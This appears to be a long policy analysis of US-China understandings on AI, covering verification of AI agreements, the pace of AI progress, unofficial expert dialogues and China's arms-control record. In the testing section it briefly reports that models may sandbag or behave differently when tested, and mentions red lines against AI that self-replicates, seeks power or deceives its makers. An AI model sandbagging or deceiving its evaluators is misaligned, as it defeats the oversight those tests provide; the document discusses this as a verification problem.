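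Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit. Every AI understanding the two have reached is weaker in form than the Iran deal, which had a detailed text and a Security Council resolution endorsing it. Because the Shenzhen rule on military AI is unwritten, the next American president could abandon it without formally withdrawing, and Beijing might not find out for years.

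## Can commitments on AI be checked?

Washington and Beijing could each detect a broken AI commitment by inspecting the other's data centres, laboratories and command posts, but neither wants to be inspected. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such reluctance is often reasonable, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal what an enemy could exploit. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone.

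### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Suppose inspectors who stay outside a data centre's fence have a 20% chance each year of catching a breach, and inspectors who read its computer logs have a 95% chance. In the earlier calculation, the required chance was 11% for a promise that is only modestly tempting to break, and 94% for one whose breach would bring a decisive lead. If the host refuses to show its logs, the remaining 20% chance is enough for the first promise but far too low for the second.

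Coe and Vaynman found that if inspections revealed nothing except whether the host was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however large the temptation. The host could admit inspectors everywhere, and its rival could respond as soon as the cheating began. (The earlier thresholds are stricter because they give a cheat a full year's head start.)

Iraq in the 1990s could not be that open without endangering Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to sensitive sites even after suspending the programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding something.

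The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. The same governments never agreed to limit aircraft. A factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how poorly equipped its forces were. A data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but like an aircraft factory, it looks the same whether it serves civilian or military purposes.

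### Inspecting a data centre

Suppose China has promised not to train models above a certain size. American inspectors outside a large Chinese data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. These readings would show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that it is hard to tell what kind of work chips are doing, even with plenty of data on their use and when nobody is trying to hide it.

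Inside the building, the inspectors could count the chips and compare them with China's declarations. They might also learn how many advanced chips Chinese manufacturers can produce, and which American chips had arrived in breach of export controls. American prosecutors have brought several cases over smuggled Nvidia chips and would want the serial numbers. China would therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it had not trained any forbidden models.

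To be sure what the chips had computed, the inspectors would need the training code, the data and the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, so even an inspection that found no violation could give the laboratory's most valuable asset to a competitor. American companies would object to this as strongly as Chinese ones.

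Even a list of chip locations could be sensitive. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI to keep these locations secret, since a rival could target them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less worried, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker and colleagues are probably right about big commercial data centres, because satellites can find most of them anyway.

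The negotiators of the INF Treaty faced a similar problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any missile site at any time, then concluded that it could not let Soviet inspectors do the same. It later proposed continuous access to a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Much of the research on checking AI agreements is aimed at finding a similar method.

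### What exists and what researchers propose

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, divide verification into four checks, and a cheat needs to get past only the weakest one. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that its known data centres did no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centres.

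| Method | What it could show | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large sites and roughly how much electricity they use | Available now | They do not show what the chips compute |
| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | How many chips a country has, and where | Proposal | Chips sold before tracking began |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now | Needs many inspectors, who cannot watch constantly |
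| Power sensors and network taps on servers | Whether chips did more work than the owner declared | Proposal | Wide margins of error; the best taps need new hardware |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether a training run happened as described | Early research | A cheat may fabricate records |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs ran | Some already on sale | A skilled attacker could probably defeat them |
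| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any breach that employees know about | Possible now | Depends on how many know, and on their loyalty |
| Confidential model tests | Whether a model has dangerous abilities | Small pilots | Models may behave differently in tests |

On-site inspection is the most practical method for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use, but cites auditing experts who think the strictest form is not yet feasible. That form would combine short-notice visits with constant monitoring and require inspectors to destroy sample chips to examine them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),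 is an extreme example of this approach. It would require owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity nobody can verify, and inspectors to keep checking that the chips stay off. This would work, but governments would accept it only if they feared the technology much more than Washington and Beijing now seem to.

A state could also hide data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for checking, six of which include satellite searches for hidden sites and five of which include monitoring electricity use. Both methods work best on large sites. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A cluster of 5,000 needs about 7 megawatts, which would be normal for a factory.

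Inspectors could check a company's declared work by sampling it. As the company trains a model, it regularly saves copies and gives inspectors a short code computed from each one. The code reveals nothing about the copy's contents, but it will no longer match if the company later alters the copy. Inspectors then choose random segments of the training and repeat the computation from one saved copy to the next on chips they trust, to see whether the results roughly agree. If 1% of the segments are false, 12 random checks have an 11% chance of finding at least one, and 280 checks have a 94% chance.

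Inspectors cannot use sampling to find work that the company never declared. To find it, they would compare the chips' total work, estimated from their power use, with the declared total. If a country had two million advanced chips and the estimate could be wrong by 1%, 20,000 chips could do secret work without showing up in the comparison. That could be enough for what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale work, which includes anything that uses thousands of chips for several months.

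The repeated computations must also take place somewhere safe from theft. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. The company would supply its encrypted model, the inspectors would supply their secret tests, and only the verdict would leave the data centre. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried something similar on a small scale with Anthropic and the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined, using chips that can run a test on a model while keeping both confidential. But the partners in that pilot were friendly, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could defeat the current hardware.

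Monitoring also depends on who makes the equipment. American officials would be unlikely to trust a monitoring feature inside a Huawei chip, or Chinese officials one inside an Nvidia chip, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer simpler devices attached to the network, which they think a focused effort might produce and install within months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, warning that precise monitoring might take a device for every chip, or millions in all, and that the most powerful taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

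Whistleblowers could expose breaches of an AI agreement without any new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a breach. But the Soviet germ weapons programme also had a huge staff, and about fifteen years passed before a senior defector exposed it. In either country, an engineer who told a foreign government about an employer's models could be charged with espionage unless the agreement protected such reports. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may know enough to report a breach.

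Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Neither government's list of results from the September 2026 summit includes any work on such verification.

### How AI differs from missiles

Private companies can be inspected. While American inspectors monitored a state-owned Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. International inspectors have also visited private chemical plants since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. But when companies are private, a government may promise restraint on behalf of businesses it does not fully understand. Inspectors who find a breach also have to work out whether the government ordered it, tolerated it or did not know about it. Baker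 and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory, so that a failure to report would count against them.

The same AI model can write advertisements and plan air strikes, whereas a missile has no civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology matter most for arms control. If outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, monitoring must be more intrusive. If it is also deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, this monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Both problems apply to AI, which makes it a difficult case for arms control.

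Missiles are also hard to copy, so each one destroyed under the INF Treaty was gone for good. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A company could delete its model in front of inspectors and later restore it from a copy. Most proposals therefore concentrate on chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can manufacture. The closest precedent for these proposals is the IAEA, which keeps accounts of nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) analyses the agency's methods one by one as a guide to what might work for AI.

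Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and some American companies do the same. Anybody can download such a model, which makes it much easier to test than a missile. But no government can recall it, and users with modest resources can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An agreement could require developers to test models before publishing them, but afterwards inspectors would not know whom to inspect, because anybody could have a copy.

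### Checking four possible promises

#### Human involvement in major military operations

A breach of the Shenzhen understanding would be a major attack that software launched without a human decision. The victim would see the missiles or aircraft, but not whether a person or software had decided to launch them. Only people inside the attacker's chain of command, or a spy among them, could know. The attacker could produce a log showing an officer's approval, but the log might be forged or the approval a formality.

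Harack and colleagues think verification of detailed rules on AI weapons is very limited today and would still be limited after five years of work. The weapons move around, and armed forces do not want rivals examining them. A software update could also remove the need for human approval the day after an inspection.

The two militaries could still tell each other which decisions they reserve for people. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working through such scenarios together would help the two sides define a breach, though neither could confirm that the other actually reserves those decisions for people.

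#### Testing before release

This promise is the easiest of the four to check, because a release is public. A breach would be a missing test report, a report on a different version of the model, or results that outsiders could not reproduce. A rival could test an open model as thoroughly as its developer can, but could test a closed model only with the access ordinary customers have.

Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them safer answers. Public tests would also miss models that a company or an army uses only internally, and these could be the most powerful. A model might also perform below its real ability during a test, which is known as sandbagging. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes more thorough checks for models above a threshold of computing power, with audits of the models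 and of the companies' information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

As a smaller first step, Washington and Beijing could each test the same open model and compare results. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, though each would reveal something about its testing methods. They would also have to leave out some questions about biological weapons, because a good enough set of questions could itself help someone build such a weapon.

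#### Notice of incidents

A government breaks a promise to warn others about AI accidents by staying silent, and other countries can't easily tell whether a silent government had any accidents to report. Employees, customers and computer security firms might know about an accident before the government does, particularly if the company is hiding it. If the damage spreads abroad, the other country will notice and can check whether a warning came first. Accidents that stay within one country's borders are much harder to detect. Harack and colleagues do not think states can verify a system for detecting AI emergencies today, and say only that this may be possible after five years of serious effort.

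A government that learned through espionage that its rival had concealed an accident would have to decide whether to say so, because an accusation could expose the source and make the next accident harder to detect. Until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, the accused government can always reply that the accident doesn't qualify.

#### A limit on training

A company could break a training limit by disguising a large run in a declared data centre, using a secret data centre, or spreading the work over many small sites. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing a new site with 100,000 chips but could easily miss twenty sites with 5,000 each. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to split training between sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well.

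Satellites and spies might deter the biggest violations today, but they would not reassure a government that thinks the winner of the AI race takes everything.

### How fast the subject changes between meetings

METR, an American research group, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Several 2026 estimates, including those in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AI Security Institute) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic), suggest that this length doubles about every four months.

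If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, officials who meet annually would face systems that can complete tasks about eight times as long as the systems they last discussed could. With two meetings a year, the factor would be just under three. At the same rate, task length would double seven times, a factor of 128, in the 28 months between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the New York talks of September 2026.

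The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days for models since 2024, which gives a factor of about 17 a year. The slower trend from 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, gives a factor of just over three.

The measurement has also become less reliable. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its results for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a length that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already reached. The trend is therefore a poor guide to what has happened since. A model that handles tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. It might be no better at designing a weapon, or it might have just become capable of designing one.

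Technical limits on AI also go out of date. The IAEA has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, but the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve it about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 8,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years and 125 in four, even if the chips did not improve. A limit based on today's figure would soon miss equally capable models, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

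Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification could at least let governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build similar ones. An annual meeting might come too late for that. The two governments could let their technical staff revise the limits between meetings, or agree to meet whenever a company is about to release a model above a set level of ability. A government that failed to call such a meeting would be easy to catch, because its rival could test the model as soon as it came out.

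## Have unofficial expert talks changed government policy?

American and Chinese experts kept discussing AI in 2025, when their governments held no talks on the subject. Such discussions can change policy only if the experts agree on a technical claim, for example that a certain weapon would make both countries less safe, and then use it to persuade people in power at home to change their government's position.

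| Step | What would show that it happened | What else could explain the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts meet and agree on a technical claim | A joint statement, or a participant who changes his mind | They already agreed |
| They carry the claim home | Briefings, memos and articles in their own country | They read it in a journal |
| The claim reaches decision-makers | Records of who told a leader what | The leader heard it from the other government |
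| The government changes its position | A new policy that rests on the experts' reasons | Cost, bargaining or new technology |

Participants in unofficial talks are usually willing to publish what they agreed, but what leaders heard in private and why they changed their minds can stay secret for decades.

### Missile defence, from Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

Supporters of unofficial talks most often cite the Soviet change of mind on missile defence. In June 1967 Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising (National Security Archive, *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War*, 2021). Kosygin would not agree to limit them, but five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed almost none.

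American scientists had been making McNamara's argument to Soviet colleagues since at least 1964 at the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) found that the scientists also formed a smaller US-Soviet study group because the conferences had limits as a place for detailed work. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the group's American side from 1962 to 1975.

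In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) recalled that the Americans in the 1964 conversations argued that a determined adversary could overwhelm missile defences by building more missiles, which would cost less than the defences did. They also argued that defences would give each side a reason to shoot first in a crisis, because a country that struck first would face only a weakened retaliation, which its defences might be able to stop.

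The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gathered this and much of the other evidence from Russian archives and interviews for *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He concluded that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society.

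The evidence about Soviet leaders is harder to interpret. Earlier in 1967, the Soviet premier, Kosygin, had told the British foreign secretary that he "fully understood" the view that defences stimulate new offensive weapons, according to a record in the National Security Archive (1967). But he rejected that view, saying that mankind could live in peace if all countries could perfect their defences. So three years after the scientists' conversations, Kosygin knew the argument, whether or not it had reached him through them, and was not persuaded.

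Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro was also narrower than it sounds. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a US government summary of the meeting, records that he objected to limiting defences alone. He said he would agree if the Americans considered offensive and defensive weapons together, and Johnson replied that this was what he had meant. Kosygin also wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first. Misunderstanding and bad timing therefore explain some of the difference between the Soviet positions in 1967 and 1972, so the scientists' influence explains less of it.

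At a Pugwash conference later in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement drew the Soviet leadership's attention. Soviet government officials attended a meeting of Doty's study group that December. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. In June 1968 the Soviet government said it was ready for talks.

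Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) describes the American arms control experts as an epistemic community, a network of specialists whose recognised expertise gives them authority on a policy question. Many of them had developed their ideas together around 1960, in a seminar at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Doty, McGeorge Bundy, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger. Bundy and Wiesner soon went to work for President Kennedy, and Kissinger later worked for Nixon, so the experts had little need to lobby the government from outside. Adler argues that the US government chose their theory as the basis for negotiations and that the theory then spread to the Soviet Union.

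### Cost, parity and the scientists

The rival explanation is that Moscow changed its position because of money and the balance of forces. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that at lunch on 25 June 1967, Kosygin told Johnson he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful purposes and would soon have to present a three-year budget. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range land-based missiles than the United States in 1967 but more by about 1970, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind. The US Senate had voted money for an American missile defence system only days before Moscow agreed to talk. The Soviet Union's own defences around Moscow worked poorly, so it had good reason to prefer a mutual limit to a race against a richer country.

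American policy on missile defence owed as much to domestic politics as to expert talks. In early 1969 Nixon and Kissinger wanted a limited system of their own, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The army had planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, and residents objected. Pugwash (2025) credits those residents with getting Congress to listen to the scientists, after which Nixon had to trade the system away for limits on the Soviet one.

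In June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress that limiting defences reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons, according to the National Security Archive. This was close to the scientists' argument, though Kissinger had wanted missile defences three years earlier. Politicians often adopt a good argument after deciding for other reasons. Soviet negotiators used the same argument, but perhaps only because the Americans liked to hear it.

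Cost and parity probably explain why Moscow wanted an agreement. They explain less well why it accepted such tight limits on defence, since its premier had recently considered defensive weapons more moral than offensive ones. The scientists may have persuaded Soviet leaders to accept the limits, or the leaders may simply have concluded that the technology did not work and that they would lose nothing by giving it up. The two explanations look about equally likely. Almost no record survives of Soviet scientists appealing directly to leaders about defensive weapons, and *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the private nature of the conferences among the difficulties for historians.

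The two governments could sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty satisfied people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side.

Participants were confident that their talks had influenced policy. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the Soviet co-chairman of Doty's group, prepared a report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that traced six treaties to Pugwash proposals, including those on missile defence, nuclear testing and biological weapons. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) reproduces parts of the report. Millionshchikov was defending fifteen years of foreign travel to the institution that had approved it, so his list is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence.

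### Why Soviet leaders listened to scientists

Evangelista argues that the influence of unofficial talks depended on how each state was governed. Leading Soviet scientists had privileged access to the country's leaders, who respected them. Once the scientists had convinced a few of these leaders, the leaders could impose the new policy on everyone else. American scientists could speak more freely but had to compete for attention with companies, the armed forces and other lobbies.

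*The paradox of state strength* (1995) compares the influence of disarmament supporters before and after the Soviet state opened up. In the 1980s, they had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989, they were freer to promote their views but less effective at getting them adopted, because more people could reach the leaders and the leaders had less power to carry out their decisions.

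Nuclear testing provides better evidence than the ABM Treaty because part of the result was visible. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismographs near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists were soon monitoring the site, although Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades and the two governments had no agreement on monitoring. The scientists had a willing leader in Gorbachev, who wanted to show that his halt to testing was genuine, but they also gave him a practical way to show it.

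Unofficial contacts also helped Moscow judge whether an American promise still had support. After Reagan announced his plan for space-based missile defences in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about such systems. Stone replied that his federation had not, and within weeks the Soviets invited the Americans to Moscow. American scientists could offer this kind of reassurance through the 1980s, but they could not stop George W. Bush from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

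Evangelista has asked whether any of this applies to China. He does not know whether Chinese scientists have the same access to their leaders, or whether those leaders could follow scientific advice if the security services opposed it. He also points out that Chinese and American scientists have far more contact than Soviet and American scientists did. A Soviet physicist in 1964 had few chances outside such talks to question an American about nuclear strategy, whereas a Chinese AI researcher can read American papers on the day they appear.

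### The dialogues on AI

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019, first led by John Allen, a retired Marine general who ran Brookings at the time, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In 2024 the group published a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. Seven years into the dialogue, R. David Edelman told Brookings that officials rely on outsiders for ideas because they do not have time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies. He said an unofficial dialogue can offer better ideas but never better access. Ryan Hass added that progress was "very jagged", and that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing.

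Edelman and Hass also reported that Chinese participants worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Bessent's promised protocol on non-state groups addresses a similar fear, but he had publicly expressed concern about attacks on American banks, so he might have proposed it without the unofficial talks.

Participants in a more technical series of talks met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and the other was a former senior official who stayed anonymous. The article does not name the Chinese participants.

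The group had spent several years on military AI. When it discussed autonomous weapons, the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions, because an American "system" could be translated into Chinese as a "platform". In one exercise, an invented country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of an error in its algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country could show that it had done extensive safety work beforehand. The former official thought this had persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond general principles.

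By 2024 the Americans hoped to finalise draft standards for testing military AI. The standards would cover accident investigations, so that the other country could trust that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to report back afterwards, which is good evidence that they passed the work on to their government. Neither government has announced that it adopted the standards.

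The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI firm Cohere had also held talks with Chinese experts, meeting twice in Geneva in 2023 with the knowledge of the White House and Beijing.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest imitation of Pugwash. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in 2023, and each of the early meetings ended with a public statement.

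| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks undue power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers about these abilities |
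| Venice, September 2024 | Governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and research on ways to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers to show that their systems will stay under human control, and red lines that outsiders can verify |

These statements show that prominent scientists from China and the West can agree on the risks of AI, but they are much weaker evidence of the US government's position. Bengio is Canadian and Russell is British, though he teaches at Berkeley, and neither has held office in an American administration. No leading developer is known to have adopted the one-third target. The 2026 incident channel resembles the preparations that scientists called for at the Venice meeting, but governments have been setting up hotlines since 1963 and could have created this one without the scientists' suggestion.

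Larger groups have since produced longer documents. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of about a hundred researchers, including some from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and American universities and companies. It lists research that rivals could share because all would benefit, such as ways to measure risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. It is more official than the others, because governments requested it at Bletchley and nominate experts to its advisory panel. The scientists still agreed in the second edition, but Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back it.

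### Did unofficial talks prepare the nuclear pledge?

Supporters of track 2 sometimes credit it with helping make possible the Lima pledge of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The subject was certainly under discussion. Six months before Lima, Shanahan told DefenseScoop that AI in nuclear command was one of his reasons for taking part. Another participant said that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the 2023 Woodside summit without track 2, because officials on both sides had to become comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders.

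That may be true of the decision to hold talks. But the claim comes from an anonymous participant with an interest in the answer, and the Geneva meeting that followed is evidence that the unofficial talks did little more to prepare the governments. The unofficial group had learned over several years how easily the two sides misunderstood each other, yet the official delegations arrived in Geneva expecting different conversations. Either the experts had not passed on what they knew, or the people who planned the official round had not used it.

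The wording of the pledge came from a commitment that the United States had already made alone and publicly asked China to match, so Chinese officials could have learned everything they needed from the US government. Unofficial talks may have helped them decide that the request was not a trap, but no public document from either side shows this.

### Why China does more work on AI safety

Chinese safety work has grown a great deal since 2023. Singer sees Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks as a sign that concern about such risks is no longer one-sided. In July 2025, the lab published a framework for managing these risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in international exchanges on AI safety. The framework sorts models by whether they cross "yellow lines" or "red lines" in areas such as self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons. These areas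 overlap heavily with those covered by the red lines from the Beijing meeting sixteen months earlier.

Other traces of the talks appear in Chinese policy and company commitments. In September 2024 China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published a safety framework which warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The Beijing statement had named self-copying and power-seeking as dangers that March. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, had signed that statement, and in May Zhipu was the only company from mainland China to make safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. In December seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to test their models and set up safety teams.

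In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris, as a counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, attributes its creation largely to a circle of well-connected experts that includes Yao and Fu Ying, both veterans of dialogues with foreigners. The association is a network of existing bodies and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

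Beijing's interest in controlling AI predates the dialogues, although the evidence above is consistent with their having influenced China. The government's 2017 AI plan already called for the technology to be safe and controllable. In 2021 an official expert committee issued ethical norms under which people must always be able to suspend an AI system. The committee's chairman, the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan, later signed the Beijing red lines. On human control, at least, he may have brought his government's view to the dialogue rather than adopted a foreign one there. The ruling party also has its own reasons to dislike software it cannot control, including the risk that chatbots will make political statements it disapproves of.

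The dialogues more likely influenced which dangers Chinese experts worry about. Before 2023, Chinese rules mostly covered content, data and fairness. The newer documents also cover AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their testers, two common concerns among Western safety researchers. But Chinese experts could have learned about these dangers from published papers, and the Seoul commitments gave Chinese companies an example to follow that came more from official summits than from private talks. Chinese AI models also became much more capable in these years, which made the dangers seem closer. A reasonable guess is that personal contact sped up a change that was likely anyway and made respected Chinese scientists more confident about raising these dangers at home.

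Stronger evidence would be a Chinese decision that involved a sacrifice, such as delaying an important model because it had failed one of the new tests. No such case is publicly known.

### Whom do the participants speak for?

Sceptics say that a Chinese participant cannot disagree with his government, so talking to him amounts to talking to the state, except that he cannot commit the state to anything. The physicist Andrei Sakharov said much the same about the Soviet Union. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* recounts that in a 1982 letter to Pugwash he described the Soviet delegates as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He was in a position to know, and by then the state was persecuting him. The Soviet government had chosen the delegates from the beginning and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. In China, Tsinghua is a state university, and Shanghai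 AI Lab depends on government support.

Evangelista's findings suggest that Soviet delegates could influence policy because they belonged to the system. Sakharov, who was far more independent, could not even get his letter to the meeting in time. The former official who went to Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. He did not mind, because he thought a report through Chinese intelligence would deliver the American message faster.

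This answers the complaint that the talks are pointless, but Chinese agreement is still hard to interpret. A delegate who accepts a red line may be convinced or may be repeating an instruction. The 1967 quarrel over missile defence was informative because two Soviet delegates disagreed in front of foreigners. Western participants in the AI dialogues would learn more from an open argument between two Chinese colleagues than from another unanimous statement.

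Critics of the American side say its participants represent nobody. Edelman agrees that they are not the government, and regards the distance as useful. Former officials can also pass on what they hear by talking to old colleagues "over a beer", as the Thailand participant put it. This works well while those colleagues are in office, but many were not after January 2025, and a Treasury team with few known links to these dialogues handled the AI talks that resumed in 2026. By contrast, Xi, who wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his teaching and research, is still in power.

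## Did decades of engagement change China's conduct?

When China joined the international disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, its foreign ministry had hardly any arms control specialists. In 1996 its diplomats won an internal debate against its nuclear weapons scientists, and China gave up nuclear testing. American officials had hoped for decades that regular dealings would change Chinese conduct in this way. The record varies a good deal from one kind of conduct to another, though most politicians in Washington now think the effort failed.

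### Copying, status and persuasion

*Social States* (2008), by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, examines how two decades in security institutions affected the Chinese officials who took part. Johnston describes three ways contact can change a state. A newcomer that doesn't know the rules copies other members out of caution. A member that values its standing may act against its own wishes to win approval or avoid shame. Officials may also come to believe what their foreign counterparts tell them.

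Copying had lasting effects. Ambrosetti (2010), reviewing *Social States*, recounts how Chinese diplomats in Geneva learned to write working papers and argue about technical details instead of making speeches. As the negotiations became more complicated, the foreign ministry needed more experts, who gradually took the lead in coordinating arms control policy between ministries. Their jobs depended on China staying in the talks. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) reports that the ministry, though shrinking overall, gave them their own department in 1997.

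Johnston's main example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum that Southeast Asian states founded in 1994. He argues that it convinced Chinese officials that countries in the region could make each other safer by cooperating. Ambrosetti doubts this, because much of the evidence comes from official speeches and media coverage, and because China may have valued the forum as a counterweight to American pressure. The papers China published on its arms control and defence policies in 1995 and 1998 support his doubts. China published them partly because the forum encouraged members to do so, but they contained little new information, and China had taken up the practice without coming to believe that openness makes a country safer.

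### The nuclear test ban

China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 is the best evidence that status matters. Gill and Medeiros call it the first time China had agreed with other countries to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so Chinese designers had far less data for developing new warheads without explosions. The military and the weapons laboratories had deep reservations about the treaty.

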